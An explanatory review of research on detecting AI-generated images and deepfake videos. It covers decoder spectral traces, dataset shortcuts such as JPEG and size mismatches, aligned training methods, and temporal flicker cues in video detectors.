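Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. A latent diffusion model does this on a small grid, called the latent, and then uses a decoder to upsample the grid into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder. The other half, the encoder, learned to shrink photographs to the same kind of grid. Autoregressive generators, which predict an image piece by piece, commonly end with a decoder too. Many current generators therefore still upsample, as earlier ones did.

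A typical decoder enlarges the grid eightfold in each direction. The shortest wave the grid can represent spans two cells, which become 16 pixels in the finished image, while the image can hold waves as short as 2 pixels (its Nyquist limit). Each cell holds several numbers that can describe the local texture, but the decoder has to generate all the waves shorter than 16 pixels itself.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) measured how much of the spectral change in inpainting, where a model replaces one part of a photograph, comes from the decoder. The whole photograph passes through the autoencoder, so even the background changes slightly. Encoding and decoding alone reproduced 97 per cent of the spectral shift in the background, and adding the diffusion steps contributed less than 2 per cent. But the diffusion steps did not change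 the background's latent values, so these figures do not measure how much diffusion contributes to the parts it creates.

The shift is mainly a loss of high frequencies. A photograph contains sensor noise, which varies randomly from pixel to pixel and which the small grid cannot store. If training rewards a small squared error, the decoder's best output is roughly the average of all the photographs that fit the grid, and averaging cancels the noise. This argument assumes that the encoder discards the noise, which Nebioglu and colleagues say experiments support but do not guarantee. Because a decoder changes real photographs in this way, some researchers use the altered photographs as fakes for training detectors.

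A decoder also adds regular patterns. A pattern that repeats every P pixels contains only waves at multiples of 1/P cycles per pixel, so it appears in the spectrum as isolated peaks. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues, 2025) describes such peaks at periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels and shows them in images from several generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL-E 3. Real photographs that had only passed through an autoencoder had fainter peaks.

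To see how much information the peaks carry, Mandelli and colleagues built a detector that removes the low frequencies and averages the strength at the expected peak positions. They used example images only to set its threshold, so that it flags 5 per cent of a separate set of real images. The table shows the percentage of fakes it caught for two assumed periods.

| Generator | 8 pixels | 16 pixels |
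|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 100 | 99.7 |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 100 | 100 |
| Leonardo AI | 100 | 100 |
| DALL-E 3 | 98.5 | 93.8 |
| Flux.1 | 64.4 | 51.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 59.4 | 97.4 |
| SDXL | 53.6 | 33.4 |
| Starry AI | 30.4 | 23.3 |

All these images were uncompressed. JPEG compression leaves its own 8-pixel grid, and the researchers expect simple compression to easily fool the detector.

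### A small rise at the end of the spectrum

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, report a trace that does not depend on zero insertion. The radial profile of their real images fell all the way to the highest frequency, but the profile of generated images turned upwards just before the end. If S(ρ) is the power at frequency ρ, and ρ = 1 is the highest frequency, the size of the rise is

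Δ = log₁₀ S(1) − min log₁₀ S(ρ),

where the minimum is over the last part of the spectrum. They found a rise in images from GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, and in photographs that had passed through an autoencoder. The total high-frequency power, by contrast, was higher than in real images for some generators and lower for others.

Li and colleagues traced the rise through the decoder of Stable Diffusion. After each filter, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, called an activation, to every number. A filter can only strengthen or weaken waves already present, but an activation can create new ones. For example, squaring cos(ωn) gives ½ + ½cos(2ωn), which contains a wave of twice the frequency. They argue that repeating this over many layers shifts power towards the high-frequency end of the spectrum.

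For photographs, the trained autoencoder produced a rise of 0.14, so power at the end of the spectrum was about 38 per cent above the lowest point. The rise vanished without activations and was 0.06 with random weights. Random noise with a photograph-like spectrum gave similar results, so the way the photographs were collected cannot explain the rise. Eight other autoencoders behaved similarly, and the rise was still visible after JPEG compression at quality 60.

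These experiments are good evidence that both activations and training matter, but the explanation is less certain. On a pixel grid, a new wave above the Nyquist limit appears as a lower frequency, so repeated doubling does not by itself explain why power collects at the highest frequencies. Li and colleagues present their mathematics as a simplified model that leaves out upsampling, among other things.

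### Errors from the diffusion process

The diffusion process is another source of spectral errors, besides the decoder. Its random noise is equally strong at every frequency, but images are weak at high frequencies. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) explains that broad shapes therefore emerge early, while noise hides fine detail until late.

Any shortfall should then be largest in the fine detail, and measurements support this. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) found that the gap between diffusion images and real ones grew from low to high frequencies, and that taking more steps narrowed it. In *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (2025), most spectral features of generated images scored above 0.95 for similarity to those of the training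 images, where 1 is a perfect match. The exceptions were measures of high-frequency detail.

The size of the spectral gap also depends on the kind of latent. *SPAE* (2026) compared latents generated by a diffusion model with latents encoded from real images. With a conventional autoencoder, the two spectra were nearly identical except for small deviations at high frequencies. With a newer type of autoencoder, whose latents have many more numbers per cell, the generated latents had less power than the encoded ones from the middle frequencies upwards.

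Diffusion networks can also create grids. *OP4KSR* (2026) describes a system based on the Flux generator that enlarges pictures to 4K resolution in one step. At first, its output had a visible grid that repeated every 32 pixels. The pattern was absent from the latents before the diffusion network and present after it, which rules out the decoder as its origin.

### Have the gaps shrunk, moved or persisted?

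The broad excess of high-frequency power is smaller in images from many newer generators, and images from some have less high-frequency power than real images. *CAMME* (2025) found that images from the diffusion models ADM and GLIDE had smooth spectra close to those of real images, while GAN images had more power in the higher bands. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), a survey, still calls raised high frequencies the most representative pattern, but the comparisons by Li and colleagues show that this pattern no longer holds across generators.

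Other traces appear at different frequencies depending on the generator. *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints* (2026) shows vertical stripes in the spectrum of ProGAN, an early GAN, and separate spots at other frequencies for Stable Diffusion. A detector built for one pattern may therefore miss the other. *SPARK-IL* (Bougueffa Eutamene, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early detector based on spectra was more than 99 per cent accurate on CycleGAN and StarGAN, but only 48 to 52 per cent accurate, about the same as guessing, on the other 17 test sets, which included both GANs and diffusion models.

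Midjourney and Flux 1.1 Pro images contain periodic peaks strong enough for a detector with no learned features to find. *S^2F-Net* (2026) asserts that the latest generators have effectively suppressed the structured traces of early GANs. That may be true of some generators, but these peaks are structured traces too. Periodic peaks have persisted, although their positions and strength vary between generators. Searching for peaks at a period of 8 pixels caught every Midjourney image but only 59 per cent of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, whose peaks were much easier to find at a period of 16.

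## Do image detectors recognise the generator or accidents of their training data?

Many training sets let a detector score well by recognising JPEG compression instead of a generator's traces. Researchers tend to collect real photographs from the web, where most are JPEG files of various sizes, and to save synthetic images at one size in a lossless format such as PNG. Compression and many generator traces both affect high frequencies, so removing a frequency band alone cannot show which a detector has learned.

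### File formats and sizes that give away the label

In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found this mismatch in all six of the common datasets they examined. They ran their experiments on GenImage, a large benchmark that combines ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators. Most of the photographs have a JPEG quality of 96 and sides of around 450 pixels. The synthetic images are uncompressed squares with sides of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels, depending on the generator.

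The group trained a separate ResNet-50 detector on each generator's images and tested it on increasingly compressed files. Recall, the share of synthetic images that a detector flags, dropped sharply even at quality 95, where the compression is hardly visible. The detector trained on images from BigGAN, an early generator, classified every image as real at that quality. Precision, the share of flagged images that are synthetic, stayed close to 100 per cent, so almost all the errors were missed fakes.

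This result alone does not prove that the detectors had learned to recognise JPEG. Compressed fakes would also pass as real if the detectors had learned a genuine trace of the generator and compression had destroyed it.

Real photographs make a better test because they have no generator traces to lose. Grommelt and colleagues tested the detector trained on Midjourney images on uncompressed face photographs from the FFHQ collection. The table shows how many it correctly classified as real.

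| File format | PNG | JPEG 95 | JPEG 90 | JPEG 80 | JPEG 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (per cent) | 80.45 | 94.84 | 98.93 | 99.95 | 100 |

Compression made the detector more accurate on real photographs, and the loss of generator traces cannot explain that. The detector evidently treated the effects of compression as a sign that an image was real. The result is still ambiguous, because compressing a photograph would also make it look more real to the detector if Midjourney's images had a genuine excess of fine detail and the detector had learned to look for it.

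An image's size can also reveal whether it is fake. A ResNet-50 detector first resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, which alters the fine detail of a 450-pixel photograph more than that of a 256-pixel fake. To study size separately, Grommelt and colleagues retrained the detectors on images that all had a JPEG quality of 96. These detectors did worse on real photographs that were close in size to the fakes in their training set. For instance, BigGAN's images are 128 pixels wide, and the BigGAN detector recognised most photographs as real but often failed on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

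Matching both compression and image size raised average accuracy across all eight generators from 71.7 to 82.7 per cent for ResNet-50, and from 74.1 to 85.8 per cent for a small transformer. The matched training set was less than a quarter as large as the original. However, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images lost about 7 points on Wukong, another generator with 512-pixel images, probably because the shared size had inflated their earlier scores.

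Saving every image as a JPEG is not enough to remove the mismatch. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a collection of real faces from FFHQ and synthetic ones from StyleGAN, all JPEGs. In a sample of 250 files from each class, every real file used one table of step sizes and every synthetic file used another. A program could sort the sampled files perfectly by reading only their headers.

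### Telling bias from fragility

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, propose looking at the direction in which a detector's scores move. If C(x) is the score of image x, from 0 for real to 1 for synthetic, and T is an operation such as compression, the score shift is

Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x).

The researchers average the shift in score over real images and over synthetic images. If compression only hides the evidence, scores for real images should rise towards 0.5, scores for synthetic images should fall towards it, and the two averages should roughly cancel. If they do not cancel, compression pushes images towards one label, which the researchers call a bias.

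They checked this on detectors they had given a known bias. All three detectors in the table were trained on the same 800 photographs and 800 images from the Flux generator, and only the compression of the training files differed. The shifts are averages over many JPEG qualities. The last column combines them into an overall bias between 0 and 2.

| Compressed training images | Shift, real | Shift, synthetic | Overall bias |
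|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes, at random qualities | +0.08 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Real only | −0.49 | −0.57 | 1.06 |
| Synthetic only | +0.62 | +0.25 | 0.88 |

The mismatch alone was enough to push the scores strongly in one direction or the other. Inferring a mismatch from a one-sided shift is less safe, because such a shift can also occur without any mismatch in the files. The detector that flags rows of pixels with a rapid alternation is an example. Blurring lowers its scores for synthetic rows from 1 to 0 and leaves those for real rows at 0, so the shifts add up to −1. By this measure the detector is biased, even though it relies on a genuine trace that blurring destroyed. Large shifts on real images, as in the FFHQ test, are therefore better evidence of a dataset accident than the sum of the shifts.

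Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors and found none completely free of bias. Under JPEG compression, AIDE and SPAI shifted strongly towards "real". Both analyse frequencies, and the researchers suggest that the loss of high-frequency information may have caused the shift, so these could be cases of fragility. AIDE's average accuracy on one dataset rose with compression, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift. B-Free, whose developers had matched its real and synthetic training images, was the steadiest detector under light and moderate JPEG compression.

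### Training on photographs and their reconstructions

An aligned training pair consists of a real image and a synthetic version that matches it in content, size and file format. Ideally, the only remaining difference is the generator's trace. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (Rajan, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) makes such pairs by passing each photograph through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model, without any diffusion steps. Every image the model generates also passes through the autoencoder's decoder, so a detector that learns the decoder's trace should also recognise fully generated images.

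Rajan and colleagues compared their method, AlignedForensics, with an earlier detector by Corvi and others. That detector's training set had synthetic images 256 pixels wide and many larger photographs. During training, software cropped a random piece of each image and resized it to 256 pixels. This always enlarged the pieces of synthetic images but shrank many pieces of photographs, and the detector learned that difference. When Rajan and colleagues shrank Stable Diffusion images, the detector's scores for them dropped drastically, and when they enlarged real photographs, it misclassified more of them. Resizing affected the aligned detector much less, though it too struggled with very small images.

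On unaltered images from the generator Playground, alignment raised the detection rate from 82 to 95 per cent. After random compression, resizing, blurring and colour changes, the earlier detector caught 24 per cent of the images and the aligned one 61 per cent. The aligned detector's rate rose to 76 per cent when each training batch kept paired images together. Alignment also reduced the data needed. With 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic training images, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of real images, the aligned detector caught 83 per cent of fakes and the earlier one 47 per cent.

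The group also trained a detector without any photographs, using abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs and the autoencoder's reconstructions of them. It caught at least 98 per cent of the unaltered generated images in each of six groups. It cannot have learned to do this from the content or file history of photographs, so the decoder itself must leave a trace. But it also wrongly flagged 15 per cent of real images.

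The same experiment exposed a shortcut that alignment had not removed. Some of the photographs in the main training set had traces of WebP, another lossy format, and the autoencoder did not reproduce them. The aligned detector had learned to associate WebP with real images, and its scores for synthetic images fell drastically as WebP compression increased. The detector trained on graphics patterns was much more robust. WebP should damage the decoder's trace about equally for both detectors, so the difference in robustness probably comes mainly from the earlier WebP compression of the training photographs.

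Aligned detectors can also depend too heavily on one decoder. The best version by Rajan and colleagues caught only 26 per cent of images from Flux.1, whose latents have 16 numbers per cell instead of the usual 4. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the method with two other autoencoders and also found that the detectors worked on images from generators that used the same autoencoder but did poorly on others. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) argues more generally that a single source of reconstructions limits the range of traces a detector can learn.

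B-Free, the method in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024), adds the diffusion steps. It uses a version of Stable Diffusion designed to replace part of a picture, but gives it nothing to replace, so the model regenerates the whole picture with the same content. Compared with plain reconstructions, the regenerated images differ from the originals at lower frequencies as well. B-Free also adds edited versions in which a new object replaces an existing one.

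The same network was trained on several kinds of synthetic images and tested on ten sets of images. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on real images and on synthetic ones.

| Synthetic training images | AUC | Balanced accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from descriptions of the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9 |
| Autoencoder reconstructions | 0.946 | 80.7 |
| Regenerated with diffusion steps | 0.947 | 81.4 |
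| Reconstructions and edited versions | 0.955 | 83.9 |
| Regenerated and edited versions | 0.980 | 92.2 |

Switching from descriptions to reconstructions raised accuracy by 19 points but barely changed the AUC. The first detector already ranked most fakes above most real images, but many of its scores were on the wrong side of the threshold. The diffusion steps added less than a point on their own and about 8 points when combined with the edited versions, so the extra low-frequency traces explain at most part of B-Free's success.

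Guillaro and colleagues also retrained RINE, an earlier detector, on their images without changing its design, and its accuracy rose from 65 to 83 per cent. They expect their own detector to fail on future generators that work in a completely different way.

### Dual Data Alignment

*Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi et al., 2025) argues that a reconstruction can match a photograph in content and size and still differ in its frequencies. The paper's photographs had little power at high frequencies, probably because JPEG compression had removed it. The autoencoder's decoder generates fine detail, so the reconstructions had more power there.

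They tested whether a detector would use this difference. SAFE, which looks for frequency artefacts, flagged 93 per cent of reconstructions that looked identical to the originals. The researchers then deleted the highest frequencies, starting with the top 5 per cent of the horizontal or vertical range (about a tenth of all frequency components) and increasing in stages to the top 20 per cent (about a third). Even a small cut greatly reduced the detection rate.

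Chen and colleagues think such a small loss of information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They think SAFE had learned to treat rich detail as a sign of a fake, a rule that holds only because the real photographs had been compressed. But the deleted band may also contain genuine traces of the generator. Li and colleagues found that decoders raise the power at the very end of the spectrum, which the first cut removes, so a small cut could remove most of such a trace.

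A second result has the same weakness. The group built a test set of reconstructions with the high frequencies of the original photographs, and SAFE flagged only 0.5 per cent of them. Swapping the frequencies removes the surplus detail, but also any trace the decoder left in those frequencies. Both experiments show that SAFE depends on high frequencies, but not why those frequencies differ between photographs and reconstructions.

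Nebioglu and colleagues found that autoencoders weaken high frequencies because they lose a photograph's sensor noise. The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on the photograph. A reconstruction may have less detail than a noisy, uncompressed photograph but more than one that has already lost detail to JPEG compression. A detector that treats rich detail as a sign of a fake would then be relying on an accident of the files, even though the decoder does change the spectrum.

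Chen and colleagues' remedy, Dual Data Alignment, builds each training pair in three steps. It first passes a photograph through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. It then converts both images into wave strengths and replaces the reconstruction's high frequencies with those of the photograph. The best results came from replacing every component in the upper half of the horizontal or vertical range, which leaves the decoder's values in only a quarter of the components. The last step blends the two images pixel by pixel:

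x_mix = r · x_real + (1 − r) · x_syn,

where r is a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum. With r = 0.4, for example, the blend keeps 60 per cent of the remaining difference from the photograph. The detector has to learn from what is left.

The table compares AlignedForensics with two detectors by Chen and colleagues that share a network and training settings. One was trained on plain reconstructions and the other on the fully aligned pairs. The first three rows show balanced accuracy in per cent, and the last shows the percentage of fakes detected.

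| Test images | AlignedForensics | Plain reconstructions | Dual Data Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage, fakes compressed to match | 79.0 | 86.2 | 95.5 |
| DRCT-2M (Stable Diffusion and relatives) | 95.5 | 95.8 | 97.4 |
| Synthbuster (nine generators) | 77.4 | 85.2 | 94.6 |
| Flux images | 45.0 | 64.0 | 87.0 |

The Synthbuster result supports the researchers' view of the shortcut. The test uses the same uncompressed photographs for all nine generators. The detector trained on plain reconstructions scored almost the same on eight of them, about 86 per cent. Missed fakes should have made the scores vary between generators, so most of its errors were probably false alarms on the shared photographs. If it caught nearly all the fakes, it wrongly flagged about 28 per cent of the photographs. The same calculation gives about 9 per cent after Dual Data Alignment. A detector that associates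 rich detail with fakes would make this kind of error on uncompressed photographs.

The gains do not prove that every high-frequency cue was an accident of the training data, because the method also makes a detector rely on lower frequencies, where traces survive processing better. It could therefore help even if the discarded cues were genuine.

Accuracy still depends on the choice of decoder. It averaged 90.6 per cent over seven test sets with the Stable Diffusion 2.1 autoencoder and 79.6 per cent with the version 3.5 autoencoder. Using three autoencoders together gave 89.3 per cent, so more variety did not help, perhaps because all three came from the same family. The method is also less reliable on heavily processed images from the web. Chen and colleagues noticed that even some smartphone photographs have synthetic-looking traces, probably because phones use AI to enhance them.

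### When compression seems to help

Mismatched files can distort a test even if the detector never learned from them. Training-free detectors compute a score with an existing model instead of learning from labelled fakes. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) audited several such scores on 800 photographs and 700 synthetic images from GenImage. One score passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and measures how much it changes, on the assumption that synthetic images change less. The table gives the AUC for one version of this score.

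| Test files | No further compression | JPEG 70 | JPEG 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| All files first saved at JPEG 95 | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |

Compression seemed to improve detection on the original files. The photographs were already JPEG-compressed and the synthetic images were not, so further compression affected the two groups differently. When Zhou and Wang saved all the files at the same quality before compressing them further, the improvement shrank from 0.022 to 0.011.

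Almost all of what remained came from BigGAN, for which the AUC rose from 0.879 to 0.979. The detector enlarges BigGAN's small images before scoring them, and the researchers suspect that the enlarged images interact with compression in an unusual way. They have not established how, and they had only 100 images from each generator.

Resizing plays a part. When the detector kept images at their original size, compression lowered the AUC from 0.735 to 0.693, even on the mismatched files. Saving everything at quality 95 does not fully equalise the files either, because the photographs have then been JPEG-compressed twice and the synthetic images once. Grommelt and colleagues point out that a second compression leaves its own traces, so random compression during training does not completely remove the mismatch.

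### How much is accident and how much is a fragile trace?

The best evidence of how much accidents of the training data affect detectors comes from Grommelt and colleagues, who retrained detectors after matching only the compression of the training images. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over every combination of training and test generator.

| Test compression | Original training files | All training files at JPEG 96 |
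|---|---|---|
| JPEG 95 | 53.9 | 67.2 |
| JPEG 80 | 50.6 | 59.4 |
| JPEG 60 | 50.6 | 55.1 |

At quality 95, the original detectors barely beat guessing, and detectors retrained on files with matched compression did 13 points better. Most of that gain probably comes from removing the difference in compression between real and fake training images, although the retrained detectors had also seen compressed fakes and may have learned traces that survive compression better. At quality 60, the retrained detectors were only 5 points better than guessing. They could not have learned to rely on that difference, so the cues they learned instead must have been fragile.

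Some of those fine-detail cues are genuine. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, built a detector that learns only from real images. It uses a lossless compressor to predict each pixel from its surroundings and a smaller copy of the image. The detector then computes

D = NLL − H,

where NLL is the average cost of encoding the actual pixels and H is the cost the compressor expected. For real images the two are close. For synthetic images D is larger, and the difference is greatest at full resolution, where the compressor has to predict the finest detail. The AUC exceeded 0.95 for several generators, including Midjourney and DALL-E. This detector cannot have learned a mismatch between real and synthetic training files, because it had no synthetic ones.

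Nebioglu and colleagues saved every test image in the same way to control for file format, and a detector still flagged 91 per cent of real photographs that had only been passed through an autoencoder. The decoder therefore leaves a detectable trace, but this trace shows how software processed an image, not whether the scene is invented.

Periodic peaks explain only part of what detectors find. Mandelli and colleagues removed them from uncompressed synthetic images and retested five detectors that had worked well. One lost about half of its detections, while average losses for the other four ranged from almost nothing to 26 per cent.

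No experiment has yet measured exactly how much of a detector's reliance on high frequencies comes from accidents of its training data and how much from genuine generator traces. For detectors trained on mismatched files, the mismatch probably causes most of the failure under very light compression. Under heavy compression, most of the remaining failure probably occurs because compression damages the genuine traces. Training on aligned pairs greatly reduces the mismatch problem, but detectors still depend on decoder traces, which compression can weaken and a new kind of decoder may not produce.

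## Do video and voice detectors take similar shortcuts?

A video has spatial frequencies within each frame and also temporal frequencies, which describe how quickly something changes from frame to frame, in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. The Nyquist limit is 12.5 Hz for a video with 25 frames per second and 8,000 Hz for a voice recording with 16,000 samples per second. A detector could rely on frequencies near either limit, much as an image detector relies on fine detail.

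### Detectors that look for a heartbeat

Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of facial skin, and software can estimate a person's pulse from ordinary video by tracking that change. Several deepfake detectors use this technique, called remote photoplethysmography (rPPG), because a synthetic face should have no blood flow. The argument is strongest for talking-face videos, in which a generator animates a single photograph to match a soundtrack, because a single photograph contains no pulse signal. A face swap replaces the face in real footage, so it can inherit the pulse of the person filmed.

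Harraq and Aldwairi (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, investigated what detectors of this kind learn. Their main dataset, Celeb-DF++, has real videos of 59 celebrities and fakes made with 22 methods. They took the first 160 frames of each video and averaged the red, green and blue values over the face in every frame. After dividing each colour by its average over the clip, they combined the three using a standard formula for measuring pulse:

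X = 3R − 2G, Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B, trace = X − αY,

where α is the standard deviation of X divided by that of Y. If all three colours brighten together, X and Y rise by the same amount, so the subtraction tends to cancel changes in lighting. This leaves a colour trace of 160 numbers, which a small neural network classifies as real or fake. The test videos showed only people who were absent from the training set.

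The colour trace separated talking-face fakes from real videos with an AUC of 0.998, while RhythmFormer, a neural network designed to measure pulse, reached only 0.869. RhythmFormer measures pulse better than the colour trace does, so it should have scored higher if the detectors were sensing a missing heartbeat.

Harraq and Aldwairi therefore ran several controls. The table shows the AUC of the colour trace for three kinds of fake in Celeb-DF++ and for FaceForensics++, an older collection of manipulated faces. Face reenactment animates a still face with the movements from another video.

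| Input to the detector | Talking face | Reenactment | Face swap | FaceForensics++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.888 | 0.694 |
| Background only | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.720 | 0.537 |
| Face, frames shuffled | 0.521 | 0.505 | 0.496 | 0.504 |
| Face, 0.7–4 Hz (heart rate) | 0.943 | 0.809 | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| Face, 4–12 Hz | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.798 | 0.637 |

On talking-face videos, detection worked as well from the background as from the face, even though the background has no pulse. Shuffling the frames, which keeps every colour value but destroys their order, reduced detection almost to chance. The cue must therefore be in how colour changes over time.

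The 4–12 Hz band, which is too fast for a heartbeat, was more informative than the heart-rate band for every kind of fake. The heart-rate band reached 0.943 on talking faces, so this comparison alone doesn't rule out a pulse signal. But when the researchers repeated the work with new code and a different classifier, the heart-rate band of the background alone gave an AUC of 0.698, so at least some of the information in that band doesn't come from blood flow.

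### Which frequencies the heartbeat detectors use

A detector may not use a band even if that band contains enough information to identify fakes. Harraq and Aldwairi tested which frequencies mattered to detectors trained on complete traces by altering the extracted traces and leaving the videos unchanged. The table shows how many of the altered traces the detectors misclassified.

| Change to the extracted traces | Misclassified (per cent) |
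|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Synthetic pulse added to fakes | 2.5 |
| 0.7–4 Hz (heart rate) removed from real traces | 3.7 |
| 4.5–7.8 Hz removed from real traces | 9.0 |
| 7.8–11.1 Hz removed from real traces | 15.7 |
| 12–12.5 Hz noise added to real traces | 99.8 |

Adding a pulse to the fakes changed almost nothing. Removing the heart-rate band from real traces did less harm than removing either of two other bands of the same width. Without these control bands, the small rise to 3.7 per cent might have suggested that the detectors used the pulse. RhythmFormer, however, misclassified 13.7 per cent of real traces when the heart-rate band was removed, compared with 5.1 and 1.4 per cent for the control bands. It did use the frequencies it was designed for, but it was the weakest of the four detectors.

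The last row of the table shows the main cue, a wave near 12.5 Hz that alternates from one frame to the next, like the row of pixels with values 10, 12, 10, 12. In talking-face fakes, 26 per cent of the trace's power was between 12 and 12.5 Hz, compared with 1.4 per cent in real videos. When the researchers raised real traces to the fakes' level in this band, the detectors classified nearly all of them as fake. When they removed 4–12 Hz from the fakes, the detectors still caught more than 98 per cent, because the alternation just above 12 Hz remained.

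Differences in file format do not explain the result, because the AUC was still 0.986 after the researchers matched frame rate, resolution and encoding. Heavy compression lowered it to 0.857, and retraining the detector on compressed videos raised it to 0.931.

### Where the flicker comes from

Harraq and Aldwairi tested whether generators create the flicker by making fakes from 199 real videos. Two reenactment generators, LivePortrait and TPSMM, animated the first frame of each video to follow the movements in the rest. Each fake therefore had the same person, scene, movement and final encoding as its source.

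The colour trace distinguished these copies from their sources. When the generator produced the whole face crop, the AUC was 0.931 for LivePortrait and 0.896 for TPSMM. The share of power between 4 and 12 Hz rose from about 10 per cent in the source videos to 17.8 and 14.3 per cent, respectively. As a control, LivePortrait rebuilt each frame from that same frame, without animation. The share of high-frequency power barely changed, and the AUC fell to 0.582, with a confidence interval that included 0.5.

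So the flicker seems to arise when a generator makes a sequence from a still picture. Harraq and Aldwairi hypothesize that the small colour errors in one frame are unrelated to those in the next. The test sets had only 32 to 34 clips of each class, and the frame-by-frame control was possible with only one generator. The alternation near the Nyquist limit was much stronger in the talking-face fakes than in these copies, so some of it may come from how other generators write or encode their output.

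The pattern fits the other columns of the first table. Talking-face and reenactment generators create the whole frame, so the background flickers too. Face swaps and the FaceForensics++ manipulations keep real footage around the face, and the background was a much weaker cue in those videos.

### Real videos that look fake

So far, the flicker looks like a genuine generator trace, similar to those that decoders leave in images. Detectors that had learned to recognise it specifically should accept real videos from any source. The table shows the percentage of real videos that the detectors wrongly flagged. The YouTube videos went through the same collection process as the real videos in Celeb-DF++. CLIP is a general-purpose image network, used here with a small classifier on top.

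| Detector | Fakes in training | YouTube | FaceForensics++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour trace, face | Talking face | 1 | 99.1 |
| Colour trace, background | Talking face | 3 | 77.8 |
| CLIP | Talking face | 38 | 86.0 |
| Colour trace, face | All 22 methods | 18 | 99.7 |

The face detectors flagged over 99 per cent of the real FaceForensics++ videos as fake. They had apparently learned what the real videos in one collection look like, and they treated most others as fake. A new classifier, trained to tell real Celeb-DF videos from real FaceForensics++ videos, reached an AUC of 1.000 with the same kind of trace. Its AUC stayed near 0.5 with randomly assigned labels.

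Part of the reason may be that real videos differ in how much they flicker. The real FaceForensics++ videos had 13.4 per cent of their power between 4 and 12 Hz, about twice the 6.3 per cent of the real Celeb-DF videos in the reenactment test. A rule that treats flicker as a sign of a fake will fail on such footage, even though generators do cause flicker. A new threshold would not help much, because the detector trained on talking faces had an AUC of 0.504 on FaceForensics++, where chance is 0.5.

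These classifiers copy the general design of published heartbeat detectors but are not the published systems themselves. The one published system that Harraq and Aldwairi managed to run, DeepFakesON-Phys, reached only 0.575 on the talking-face videos. The study shows that these detectors don't need to find a pulse, but it doesn't show that fakes lack one. Harraq and Aldwairi recommend that developers of heartbeat detectors routinely report controls like these.

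Their results also show how testing on training videos can make a weak detector look strong. A combination of pulse and lip-region frequency features scored 0.929 when real test videos also appeared in the training set, and 0.634 when the test used only new people. CLIP scored 0.957 alone and 0.938 with the same features added.

### Nine detectors that see the whole face

Most video detectors receive the full image of a face, so they could use movement, texture or flicker. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*, tested nine video detectors on FaceForensics++. Three use convolutions that span several frames, three use recurrent networks (which process frames in order), and three use transformers.

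For a clip of T frames, they describe how the brightness of a small patch changes over time as a sum of waves,

X(ωₖ) = A(ωₖ) · e^(iP(ωₖ)), with ωₖ = k/T cycles per frame.

A is the strength of each wave, and P is its phase, which sets when the wave peaks. The test weakens A at a few chosen frequencies, leaves P unchanged, and converts the result back into a clip. Much of the timing of blinks and lip movements depends on phase, so the researchers kept it to disturb the flicker statistics more than the visible motion.

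Suppressing the most damaging frequencies lowered the AUC by up to 41.2 per cent for recurrent detectors, 36.8 per cent for convolutional ones and 30.6 per cent for transformers. In a harsher test, Gu and colleagues removed information about wave strength and left only the phase. The nine detectors' average AUCs on six other video collections fell from 0.77–0.92 to 0.52–0.65.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned shortcuts based on wave strength. The results show that the detectors depend on wave strength, but suppressing a band cannot show why. Genuine movement also has a strength at each frequency, and the researchers acknowledge that keeping the phase does not guarantee that the movement survives. The detectors also scored well on unaltered videos from other collections, which suggests that they had learned more than a peculiarity of FaceForensics++. At least part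 of the drop in performance could plausibly come from damage to a genuine but fragile trace of manipulation.

Harraq and Aldwairi's colour traces, by contrast, barely worked on FaceForensics++, where the fakes had no excess power between 4 and 12 Hz. The two findings are compatible, because averaging a whole face into one colour may cancel flicker that varies across the face, while a detector that processes every pixel can still use that flicker.

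### Training against changes in the temporal spectrum

Gu and colleagues' remedy, SpInShield, adds a small helper network to the detector's training. This network rescales the strength of each temporal frequency in a training clip by a factor between about 0.55 and 1.8, and learns which changes disturb the detector most. The detector processes the original and rescaled clips with the same weights and learns to label both correctly.

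Two further penalties discourage the detector from using wave strength. One applies when it gives different answers for the two clips, and the other when a second helper network can tell from the detector's internal features which clip was rescaled. The finished detector runs without either helper.

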